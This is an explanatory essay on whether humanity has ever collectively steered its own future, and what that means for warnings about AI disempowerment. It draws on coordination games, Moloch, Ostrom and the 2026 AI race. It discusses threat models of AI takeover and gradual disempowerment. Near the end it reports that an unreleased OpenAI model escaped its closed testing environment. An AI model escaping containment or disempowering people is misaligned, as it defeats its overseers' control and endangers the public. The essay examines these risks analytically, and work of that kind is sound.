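# Whether humanity has ever collectively controlled its own trajectory

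## What is the claim that humanity has never steered itself?

Some researchers warn that artificial intelligence could take away humanity's control over its own future. The no-control objection is that humanity has never had this control, so AI cannot take it away. Its proponents point to the rise of farming, states and industry, which nobody chose for the species as a whole. Most of them are not complacent about technology. They think "losing control" is the wrong description of the danger, and the dispute is over what humanity stands to lose, if anything.

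In this report, a trajectory is the course of human civilization over decades to centuries. A coordination failure is an outcome that all or most parties want to avoid but that results from each following its own incentives, as when fishing fleets deplete the fish they all depend on. Selection is the spread of practices or societies because they outcompete others, whether or not anyone wanted them to spread.

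### Three senses of disempowerment

In the forum post *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel noted that discussions of AI risk used to focus on sudden extinction but now increasingly focus on the more abstract idea of "humanity losing control of its future". Writers often call this loss disempowerment, a word with at least three senses, depending on who loses control.

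A single person can lose power over their own beliefs and choices. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, apparently sent the text word for word, and came straight back for the next message. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

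Power can also pass from most people to a few. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of a group that uses AI systems to seize power and so disempowers all other humans. Humans would still decide where civilization goes, but only those in the group.

Bales uses the term disenfranchisement for a situation in which humanity loses whatever influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilization, and AI systems play the key role instead. A world ruled by the whims of one human dictator would not meet this definition, because a human would still be shaping it. The loss can also happen without conquest. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that investors may ask why they should put money into human workers when fully automated firms promise better returns.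 Duvenaud and his co-authors call the wider process gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end civilization or human influence over it, adds that the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic means of winning their influence back, a condition that handing a task to a machine does not meet.

The objection that there was never any control to lose applies only to humanity as a whole. Individuals and the citizens of a country can lose control they once had. For example, someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters used to write them, and people living under a new AI-backed dictatorship used to have some say in their government.

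### The argument in premises

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity can lose control of its trajectory only if it has had that control.
2. Humanity has never had control of its trajectory.
3. Therefore humanity cannot lose control of its trajectory, to AI or to anything else.

The reasoning is valid for the present. If the premises hold, humanity has no control to lose now, though it might gain control in some later decade and then lose it.

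Edward Lee, an engineer with forty years of experience in software, reached this conclusion in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), where he writes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee holds that technology evolves much as living things do, with engineers supplying the mutations, and that people have far less say over the results than they think.

Yet Lee ends by urging his readers to nudge the process, arguing that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. This raises the question of whether a crew that can redirect a supertanker lacks control of it. Lee would presumably reply by pointing to a contrast from earlier in the essay, between steering a car on a network of roads and steering one while the map changes with every turn. So his "no" depends on a demanding idea of control, and premise 2 becomes much harder to defend on a looser one.

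Using the argument to dismiss the warning requires an additional premise, that the warning is only about loss of control.

### The conceptual and the historical version

Most of the dispute is over premise 2, and people hold it for two different reasons.

The conceptual version of the claim is that humanity is not the kind of thing that can control anything. Control requires an agent that forms an aim and acts on it, and billions of people with no common government or procedure for making decisions are not a single agent, any more than the world's left-handers are. Lee relies on this idea when he asks who "we" are supposed to be and calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". He gives no argument for it and turns at once to narrower candidates, such as Silicon Valley's engineers and Wall Street's investors. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin,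 Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe humanity as different from a company or a state in kind as well as in size. They say it has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives, and no designed mechanism for checking its results and correcting its course.

The historical version of the claim is that humanity could in principle control its trajectory but never has. Garfinkel finds no one in the past ten thousand years who decided that farming would displace foraging, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition stays strong or chance plays a large part.

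In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper that Garfinkel supervised, Guive Assadi attributes the spread of farming to selection. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, so Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they could have. They had no such choice because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the globe. "Could have controlled its course" therefore has to mean that nothing in the nature of humanity ruled out control, even when people lacked the means to exercise it.

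The same view has supporters outside the debate about AI. The physicist Tom Murphy, writing about ecological collapse in *The ride of our lives* (2022), argued that humans had never really steered their path as a species. In his view, adopting fire, farming, science and fossil fuels was never a true choice, because each gave its users a short-term advantage and groups that declined them lost out. He compares humanity to children on an amusement ride with an ornamental steering wheel. Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design and media arts at UCLA, told Pew Research Center that humans are not in charge of important decisions now and "rarely or never have been". This is one expert's opinion, and the word "rarely" allows for occasional control, which would make premise 2 false.

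The two versions have different implications for the future. If humanity is the wrong kind of thing to have control, then no treaty or technology will ever give it any, and a call for humanity to take charge of AI can only be shorthand for some government or coalition taking charge. If humanity has merely never managed it, the past is weaker evidence about the future because, as Assadi points out, for most of history nobody had the technology to build a world government capable of solving global coordination problems. Murphy quotes the writer Ronald Wright, who held in the same passage that people have never controlled the human experiment and that they must now bring it "under rational control". That demand makes sense only on the historical version, which leaves open the possibility that humanity could gain control.

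A long record of deliberate, successful global decisions would count heavily against the historical version of the claim, but less against the conceptual version, whose defenders could credit every such decision to the states that made it rather than to humanity.

### Which premise each reply attacks

The most direct reply, made by Chin and colleagues, is that humanity did have control, which denies premise 2. They define control, roughly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat." Murphy uses the same image to assert the opposite. Chin and colleagues offer little history in support, and their verdict is hard to reconcile with their own view that nobody sets humanity's goals, which emerge from the dealings of billions of people. A stronger case would name large outcomes that people chose and then got.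 Assadi offers some support for such a case. Although he takes the power of competition very seriously, he notes that certain political constitutions and many features of the world religions have endured without any obvious competitive advantage. Garfinkel likewise allows that a group such as the early Christians can have a fairly lasting influence, but influence by a sect or a founding assembly still falls short of control by humanity.

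Humanity may also have had control without using it, just as a citizen who has never voted can still lose the right to vote. An unused power to change the course of events is called latent control, as opposed to exercised control. Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, similarly holds that a party has power over others if it can direct what they do, even if it never does so.

This reply depends on an ambiguity in the word "had". If having control means exercising it, premise 2 may well be true, but premise 1 is false, because people can lose powers they have never exercised. If having control means possessing the power, premise 1 holds, but the example of farming no longer establishes premise 2 on its own. The absence of any decision to take up farming is evidence that nobody exercised control. We need a further argument to show that the power was missing, such as Assadi's point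 about Stone Age coordination, and that argument gets weaker as history approaches the age of telegraphs and international conferences.

A reader who replied to Garfinkel's post made a similar suggestion, that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might destroy humanity's potential to control its future, even if humanity has never actually had control. "Potential" can mean latent control, or a power that humanity does not yet have but might one day acquire. In the second case, both premises can be true, because humanity would lose an opportunity, and the objection does not deny that opportunities can be lost.

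One can also accept the whole argument but deny that it answers the warning, because it assumes without saying so that the warning is only about control. Garfinkel himself prefers other descriptions of the danger, among them that even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them. His example is *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humanity inside a simulation. The people in the simulation may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives.

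Bales's definition of disenfranchisement avoids the objection in a different way. It compares humanity's influence with what it would otherwise have been, so humanity can be disenfranchised even if it would have had only modest influence. It also counts the influence of humans who are scattered and at odds with one another. Humanity therefore doesn't need to act as one, which makes the conceptual version of the objection much weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly places human agency on a scale from 0, for none, to 1, for strong influence, so human agency can decline even if it was never at 1.

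Garfinkel points out that aligning AI would not remove the danger as he describes it. AI systems that behave roughly as their users intend could still leave people with little influence, or deeply dissatisfied with the world they live in. He suggests that a missed chance to coordinate over AI might look like the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. That failure had much more to do with politics than with the bomb's design.

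## What would count as humanity controlling its trajectory?

Two historians could agree on every fact about the spread of farming and still disagree about whether humanity was in control, because one has a stricter standard for control. Edward Lee answers "no" in *Are We Losing Control?* and Chin and colleagues answer "yes" partly because their standards differ in this way. Lee uses the image of a driver on a known network of roads, whereas Chin and colleagues offer a definition.

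### Setting goals and getting them

Their definition requires setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, when the result is not "a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. A person who sets out to win the lottery and wins has not controlled the outcome either, because they could not do it reliably. Control does not require certainty, and Chin and colleagues say that no one ever has "absolute control".

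They list four requirements for control, which are easiest to see in one of their recurring examples, a delivery company.

The company must be able to set and change its goals. It wants to deliver parcels on time and at a profit, so it gives a driver a route. If bad weather closes the road, it has to find another way to send the parcels, or cancel the delivery if every other way costs too much.

It also needs a control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Head office might learn from a driver's phone call that a van is running late, send a second van, and then check whether the parcels arrived. Head office cannot drive the vans itself, so many of its interventions are indirect, such as offering a bonus to drivers who meet a target.

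The third requirement is having enough different responses to deal with whatever happens. In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, this is called requisite variety. A company with only one van may have an excellent control loop, but it will still fail its customers when the van breaks down.

Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole wherever they affect each other. The company isn't affected if a driver wants to learn the guitar after work, but it is if a driver dumps parcels in a hedge to get home early.

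Chin and colleagues distinguish being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal, and note that it is possible to control one goal but not another. A delivery company, for example, can control whether parcels arrive without controlling how a driver takes each bend. Humanity might therefore control one thing, such as the use of a particular chemical, without controlling its own trajectory.

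### Is humanity in the driver's seat?

Chin and colleagues say that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, but that it has largely been "in the driver's seat". These claims are less contradictory than they sound, because their definition of control does not require a central authority or a designer. Their model case is mathematics, which nobody runs and which was never given the goal of discovering mathematical truths. An observer can still infer that goal from what mathematicians do, and the field reliably achieves it. If this counts as control, humanity might also be in control without anyone directing it.

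The difficulty is in inferring the goal from the behaviour. For mathematics, other evidence can support the inference. Mathematicians say that they want true theorems, and when one of them publishes a faulty proof, others look for the error and correct it. Inferring humanity's goal from the result alone would make failure impossible. By that reasoning, farming must have been humanity's goal because it spread over most of the world, and Assadi's main example of a change that nobody chose would count as a success for human control.

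Showing control therefore requires identifying the goal separately from the outcome, and giving some reason to think that people would have corrected course if things had gone differently. Most of the historical examples in Chin and colleagues' paper do not pass this test. Chin and colleagues describe how Christianity gained ground in Rome during the third-century Plague of Cyprian, when Christians nursed the sick whom pagans left for dead, and how religious bans on pork and beef suited farming conditions in the Near East and India. They treat these as cases of societies setting goals that served them well. But a custom that keeps people alive will tend to spread whether or not anyone adopts it for that reason, so selection explains the same facts. The examples also concern particular societies rather than goals set by humanity as a whole.

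Their modern examples are better. The United Nations set the Millennium Development Goals, and a large share of the world's governments agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. These explicit objectives seem to conflict with the claim that humanity has none, but control also requires acting on them. The clearest case is in a footnote on the ozone layer. Governments detected the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban.

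Humanity most obviously falls short on the fourth requirement, that its parts pull in the same direction. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity's control loop ideally works towards betterment, but concede that it "occasionally" does counterproductive things such as going to war. Wars set parts of humanity against each other, so even occasional ones are a reason to doubt that humanity is largely in control.

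The two claims are compatible if being in the driver's seat means controlling some things some of the time. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that humanity has largely been in control "throughout history". Murphy denies that humanity was ever in the driver's seat, but he is talking about "the decisions that have mattered most", so he could accept the ozone case without changing his mind about farming or fossil fuels.

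### Influence without control

The fact that people made the modern world does not by itself show that they controlled how it developed. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) discusses an example from Philip Pettit, who treats control as influence that gives a process a direction. Someone who waves their arms in the middle of a junction influences the traffic, but only by causing chaos. A police officer who does the same thing controls the traffic, because the cars then move in the pattern the officer intends. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett 2019) separates causation from control by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. A person who throws a stone causes its whole flight but cannot change its path after letting go, whereas a drone pilot can change the drone's path while it is in the air.

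The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson applied a similar distinction to whole societies in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). He wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson also argued that grand plans fail because everyone who would rather make their own plans opposes anyone who tries to plan for them. He thought that people credit legendary founders such as Romulus with designing institutions that actually grew out of the circumstances and habits of their time.

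Ferguson's observation supports the no-control objection, but he overstated it when he wrote that "no constitution is formed by concert". Twenty years later, a convention in Philadelphia drafted the US Constitution.

The economist Friedrich Hayek took up Ferguson's idea and drew a more moderate conclusion. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), he blamed the ancient Greeks for the habit of dividing everything into the natural and the artificial, which leaves no place for things that people produce without planning them, such as language and money. In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), he argued that people can still influence an order nobody designed. A chemist can't build a crystal by putting each molecule in place, but can create the conditions in which one forms, and so determine its general character. Hayek thought that people can similarly shape a society's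 overall order by changing the rules everyone follows, though they can't determine its details.

### Four degrees of control

These distinctions suggest a scale, from the weakest relation people could have to their trajectory to the strongest:

1. Causing: people's actions produce the outcome, whether or not anyone intends it.
2. Blocking: people can prevent some of the outcomes they do not want.
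3. Choosing a direction: people choose among broad courses and get roughly the one they chose, though not its details.
4. Steering with foresight: people choose the long-run course with a fair idea of where it leads, and correct it when it drifts.

The no-control objection does not refute the claim that people caused humanity's trajectory, for example by clearing fields and digging coal. But causing something is influence without control, as when a person waving their arms at a junction affects the traffic without directing it. Showing that people caused the trajectory therefore does little to answer the objection.

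Blocking an outcome is a form of control, so a single case in which the world saw a danger coming and prevented it would refute the claim that humanity has never controlled anything. It would not refute the claim that humanity has never controlled its trajectory, because people can block the outcomes they all reject and still end up somewhere none of them wants to be. Ingham shows how this can happen in Pettit's model of democracy, in which a government may do anything that does not break a norm every citizen accepts. Suppose that two countries share only one norm, that there must be no nuclear war. One wants open borders and objects to an endless arms race because it closes them. The other wants every nation to stand on its own and objects because the arms race makes nations dependent on allies. Since each rejects the other's reason, the arms race breaks no norm they share, and it continues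 although neither country accepts it.

The evidence on choosing a direction is mixed. Assadi, who doubts that humanity chose much of its past, grants that deliberate choices have shaped events "at least on the scale of centuries". One of his examples is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He thinks they give up an economic advantage by doing so. If he is right, competition does not dictate everything. But individual countries made these choices, and it is not obvious that they add up to a choice by humanity.

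Assadi's standard for a chosen future is fairly lenient. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts if the most powerful actors would have accepted it. Competition can also be part of a chosen future if someone set it up for a purpose, as with elections. But the standard concerns the choices of "dominant actors", which could mean a handful of governments. Whether their decision would also be humanity's depends on whether humanity can be an agent at all.

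The objection is strongest against steering with foresight. Perhaps the nearest counterexample is a remark by John Adams, which Assadi quotes. Adams wrote in 1787 that the institutions then being made in America would last for thousands of years, so it was vital that they begin right. He understood that his generation's choices would have very long-lasting consequences, but knowing that is very different from knowing what the consequences would be, and he was speaking of only one country.

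### The knowledge problem

Assadi notes that to choose its future, humanity would need both to coordinate and to know a great deal about the long-run consequences of its options. He leaves open whether anyone could know that much. Like most discussions of whether humanity could steer, his paper concentrates on how billions of people or two hundred governments could agree on a course and stick to it.

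Suppose all the foragers of ten thousand years ago could have met and voted on whether to take up farming. That would have solved their coordination problem, but they would have had no idea that farming would lead to kings, taxes and standing armies. Whichever way they voted, they would have made a collective decision about their future without controlling it.

Assadi cites *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) for the sceptical case about knowledge. In it, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman asks whether governments know enough to solve social problems. As Gunn (2020) summarises the argument in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, policymakers need to know how widespread a problem is, what causes it, whether a proposed solution will work, and what the solution will cost. The last two depend on how people will react to the policy as they interpret it, in the light of everything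 else they believe. For example, if a government raises the price of fuel to reduce driving, some people will drive less, but others may decide that the government despises the countryside and vote it out. Friedman argues that each reaction has its own causes in what that person has read, heard and lived through, so a statistician could not average the differences away as random noise.

Unknown side effects are another difficulty. Kevin Corcoran argues in a series of posts on Friedman's book that someone who admits a policy will probably have unintended consequences, but cannot say what they are, does not know what harms to weigh against the expected benefits. Those benefits therefore cannot justify the policy by themselves. This seems too strong as a general rule, since people reasonably take medicines whose side effects are not fully known. The argument is more convincing when the side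 effects could be larger than the intended effect, as they were with farming.

Friedman allows that prediction may sometimes be possible, because schools and mass media give people many ideas in common. He wants social scientists to investigate, case by case, whether a population thinks alike enough for a forecast to be reliable. Shared ideas are less help in forecasting over a century than over a term of office, because most of the people whose reactions will matter have not been born, and some of the ideas they will act on do not yet exist.

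One reply is that steering requires less foresight than this. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees by measuring the temperature and responding, without forecasting the weather. Humanity could likewise proceed by trial and error, watching for harm and changing course when it appears. This is a good reply for problems that people can detect quickly and undo. But Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that took one reading a year could not control a room. They also hold, following a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, that decision-makers need a good model of what they are trying to control, including the future effects of their own interventions.

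Feedback also helps only while a change can still be reversed. Farming changed human life over thousands of years, too slowly for any one generation to see the whole change. By the time anyone could have compared the two ways of life, farming was feeding far more people than foraging could, and most of them would have starved if humanity had gone back to foraging.

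## How does competition produce outcomes that nobody chose?

A small example with numbers shows how a coordination failure can arise even among people who see it coming.

Ten countries share a problem, such as smoke that drifts across their borders. Each can clean up its own factories for, say, $1 billion, and each clean-up is worth $300 million to every one of the ten, including the country that pays for it. A country that acts alone therefore loses $700 million. If all ten act, each pays $1 billion and receives $3 billion in benefits, a gain of $2 billion. But if only nine act, the tenth pays nothing and gains $2.7 billion.

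| Other countries that act | Gain from acting | Gain from not acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A country is 0.7 better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. So all ten keep their money and gain nothing, although each could have gained 2 if all had contributed. The same thing happens whenever a party would give up more by acting than it would get back, but less than the whole group would get.

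Each government has done its sums correctly, and a cleverer one would reach the same answer. Nor is any of them wicked for refusing to pay. Many voters would say it is a finance minister's job to refuse to take 0.7 from her own citizens for the benefit of foreigners.

The countries in this example could also avoid this outcome in several ways. If four of them could bind themselves to pay, each would gain 0.2, even though the other six would each gain 1.2 without paying. A fine of more than 0.7 for not paying would make paying the better choice. Repeating the decision can help too. Suppose the countries face the same choice every year, and all of them stop paying for good once anyone cheats. A country that cheats in the first year gets 2.7 and nothing afterwards, whereas if everyone keeps paying, each country has 4 by the end of the second year. Even entirely selfish governments could then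 cooperate, provided that they can see who has paid and will still be dealing with each other next year.

### The tragedy of the commons

The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is not enough to make a group act on it, because each member would rather the others did the work. He expected small groups to do better than large ones, since each member's share of the benefit is larger. He also expected a group to succeed if one member gains enough to make acting alone worthwhile. If clean air were worth 1.2 to one of the ten countries, that country would clean up whatever its neighbours did, and they would benefit from its effort. Other groups succeed by offering contributors something that free riders can't have, or by punishing the free riders.

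Three years later, the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its best-known name in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. When herders share a pasture, whoever adds a cow gets all its milk, but everyone bears the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Assadi points out that Hardin saw only state action as a solution. The state could manage the pasture itself, or divide it into private plots and enforce the owners' rights.

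Hardin's view has a bleak implication for humanity as a whole, since there is no world state to do either.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extended this kind of reasoning to civilization in general. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for the prisons, factories and armies of the modern world. He asks who keeps such a world going if everyone hates it. His answer is Moloch, by which he means competitive dynamics that force everyone to give up things they value. He personifies the system as a literary device, to show how little it resembles a person.

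Alexander works through fourteen examples. In one, a clothing manufacturer would like to pay his workers more, but if he raised his prices to do it, his rivals would undercut him and he would go bankrupt. In another, countries buy missiles that sit unused in silos, because a country without them might be invaded by a neighbour that has them. In a third, rats on an island live well and make art until the population outgrows the food supply. Then a sect of rats gives up art to spend more time foraging. Its members starve less often than the rats that still make art, and within a few generations there are no artists left.

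He finds one pattern in all of these. People competing for one thing get a chance to do better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it outcompete those who refuse. Once everybody has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage, and the thing they sacrificed is gone. The process then repeats with the next value, and if the competition is fierce enough, it ends only when nothing is left to sacrifice.

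Alexander's examples are less alike than he suggests. The manufacturer, like the ten countries, faces bad incentives. He has kept his values and could act on them if someone changed the rules. The rats are a case of selection. Rats that make art leave fewer descendants, so art can disappear without any rat losing interest in it. Selection is harder to escape than bad incentives, because a population that has lost its artists may have no members left who want art back.

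A third kind of trap is easier to escape. Alexander imagines a country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who does not. Every citizen hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the rest. Each would stop if everyone else did, whereas each of the ten countries would keep polluting even if the other nine cleaned up. The citizens therefore need only an assurance that they will all stop together. Similarly, the scientists in Alexander's example stick with weak statistical methods, but each would gladly switch if the whole field did. Researchers have made some progress on that problem by criticising poor methods together and raising the standards of their fields.

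If competition were as destructive as the rat example suggests, human life would be little more than a struggle to survive. Alexander gives four reasons why this hasn't happened.

Spare resources can weaken competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they hardly need to compete. Alexander thinks that modern people are living through a similar period of plenty. Physical limits also restrain competition, since even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let his slaves eat and sleep. Competition can also reward people for serving others, as when firms try to please customers and politicians try to please voters. Finally, people can coordinate by making agreements and enforcing them.

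Alexander trusts only coordination to last, and expects technology to weaken the other three. A coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably because it needs them to turn up for work. If someone invents a machine that picks coffee more cheaply, that reason disappears.

So Alexander's claim that competition strips away every value that doesn't help people compete describes where an unrestrained process would end. His own list of restraints shows that it describes history so far poorly, and whether it is a good forecast depends on how long those restraints last. Assadi is also wary of taking reassurance from the modern world, because economic growth might eventually reach a limit, and population growth could then bring people back to subsistence. He adds that technology now changes too fast for selection to run to completion, because a way of life that succeeds with one set of machines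 may not succeed with the next. If technology stopped changing, selection would have enough time.

The blog Nintil argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish might be enough for niceness to win. Suppose that each of the ten governments values a benefit to another country at 5% of the same benefit at home. Cleaning up alone is then worth 0.3 plus 5% of 2.7, or about 0.44, which is well short of the cost of 1. To make it worthwhile, the governments would have to care about foreigners roughly a quarter as much as they care about their own citizens. But if 48 countries shared the air, and a clean-up was still worth 0.3 to each of them, 5% would be just enough. A little goodwill can therefore be enough when a great many people benefit. It helps less against selection, since those who pay for the good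 of others still end up poorer than those who do not.

Alexander's solution is to put someone above the competition, the way a gardener decides what grows in a garden. He considers a monarch, who has already won every contest and so should be free to ignore the incentives that bind everyone else. But real monarchs have to keep happy the generals and officials they depend on, who could replace them. Even a perfectly secure monarch would give only one person control of the trajectory, and the no-control objection is about humanity as a whole.

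### Why rational parties fail to strike a bargain

The ten countries could try to negotiate to share the gain of 20, and it seems odd that intelligent governments would forgo it. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon raised a similar question when he asked why states ever fight. War destroys lives and property, so two states would both do better to agree in advance on whatever division the fighting would have produced.

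Suppose two states, A and B, are disputing territory worth 100. War would cost each of them 10, and both put A's chance of winning at 60%. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than fighting.

Now suppose that A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. War is now worth 80 to A, but B doesn't know about the weapon and will concede 70 at most, so no deal will satisfy both. A could say that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak state would say the same to get better terms. A could show B the weapon, but B might then find a defence. This is Fearon's problem of private information. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy prevent the retaliation.

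Fearon's other reason is that states can't commit themselves. Suppose two states, A and B, both know everything, including that A will be much stronger in ten years. They could agree on a 60–40 split today, but nothing would stop A from coming back later for the rest. Even if A sincerely promises not to, B has reason to fight now, while it has a chance. Companies solve this problem with contracts that courts enforce, but as Assadi notes, no one can extract binding commitments from sovereign states.

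Both problems affect the ten countries too. Each country knows better than its neighbours how much it values clean air, and has a motive to understate that value so that others will pay more. Each can also sign an agreement and then secretly break it.

Assadi suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had realised how large a war they were starting. Fearon's argument implies that better judgement would not have fully solved the problem, and that it would also help to have ways to verify what others say and hold them to their promises.

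### The fishers of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often manage this without a state. One of her examples, which Assadi retells, is the fishing community of Alanya, on the Turkish coast. In the 1970s the fishers there agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the fishing grounds into numbered sites, spaced so that boats at one did not interfere with boats at the next. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting site and then moved one site every day, so everyone had a turn at every site over the year.

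The rota removed a reason to fight over the best places. It also made cheating easy to detect, because anyone who fished at the wrong site was in the way of the person whose turn it was. The fishers monitored and enforced the rota themselves. Assadi mentions other cases from Ostrom's work, including farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have avoided overusing common land for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who share scarce water.

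These cases refute Hardin's assumption that only a state can prevent the tragedy, though not his claim that tragedies happen. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared arrangements that lasted with others that failed. In the lasting ones, it was usually clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. The users had a say in changing the rules, and they either did the monitoring themselves or had monitors who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, disputes were cheap to settle, and the government let the users run their own affairs.

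Some of these conditions hold among states. States write their own rules, they deal with each other for as long as they exist, and a handful of them often cause most of a problem. Assadi cites the worldwide campaign to limit ozone-damaging chemicals as a success of this kind, achieved without a world government.

Other conditions are harder for countries to meet. The fishers could see a boat at the wrong site, but a country can hide a weapons laboratory. The fishers could also refuse someone a licence, whereas nobody can stop a country from using the atmosphere. International penalties are also weak. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries build civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build a bomb. A government that wants a bomb badly enough can do without the help. Finally, the fishers enforced their own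 rota, but they lived in a country with police and courts, which presumably made quarrels over fishing sites less likely to end in killings.

The most serious difference is how much a cheat can gain. A fisher who cheats gains a good day's catch and has to face the neighbours the next morning. A state that breaks an arms agreement might gain so much power that the others could no longer punish it. In the repeated version of the ten-country example, the prospect of losing 2 in every later year deters cheating, but it wouldn't deter a country that no longer needed the others. Ostrom's conditions are therefore most likely to hold for problems that are slow, visible and recurring. They apply poorly to a race whose winner might keep the lead for good.

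### Competition that people set up on purpose

People also set up some competition on purpose, which is why Assadi allows it a place in a chosen future. Voters and lawmakers set up elections because they want politicians to compete for votes. Governments enforce contracts and prosecute price-fixing because they want businesses to compete for customers. Although nobody chooses the price of bread in such a system, people chose the system partly for its effect on that price, whereas nobody set up the process that spread farming.

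An outcome nobody chose may still come from a process that somebody did choose, much as Hayek's chemist creates the conditions for a crystal to form without placing the molecules. But people who set up a competition may not like its results. Alexander cites figures showing that only 9% of Americans approved of Congress, while 62% of those who knew who represented them approved of that person. Each member had done well at pleasing one district, but together they formed a Congress that the country disliked.

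Promoting competition can also get in the way of coordination. A government that wants firms to compete will forbid them to make pacts with one another. That is usually wise, because most pacts between competitors come at their customers' expense, but it becomes a problem if the firms are competing to do something dangerous.

### The AI race

The leading AI companies say they are in this position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, describes the competition as both commercial and national. They write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Governments protect markets for the same reasons. Countries also have a growing security stake in the most capable systems, and nobody set up the rivalry between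 countries for a purpose.

By then the leaders of several companies had said publicly that they favoured slowing down. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit does not establish that the law forbids such talks. But the complaint isn't absurd, because firms that agree to hold back their products also spare each other an expensive contest, and an outsider may struggle to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

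When Altman called for limits on AI, Landymore (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, "If only there was someone who could do something ..." Altman could reply, as Alexander's clothing manufacturer would, that if one company stops, the others will carry on and the danger will remain.

That defence is only partly convincing, because companies have slowed down on their own. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the pause to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as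 critical. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

So competition is not yet fierce enough to put a company that hesitates out of business. But the pauses have been short, and they partly served the companies' own interests. Amodei said that Anthropic delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to run a copy. A company that prevents the theft of its own model keeps much of the benefit, unlike a country that cleans the air for nine others, so we would expect even selfish firms to show this kind of restraint. Development also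 continued despite the pauses. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. By then OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

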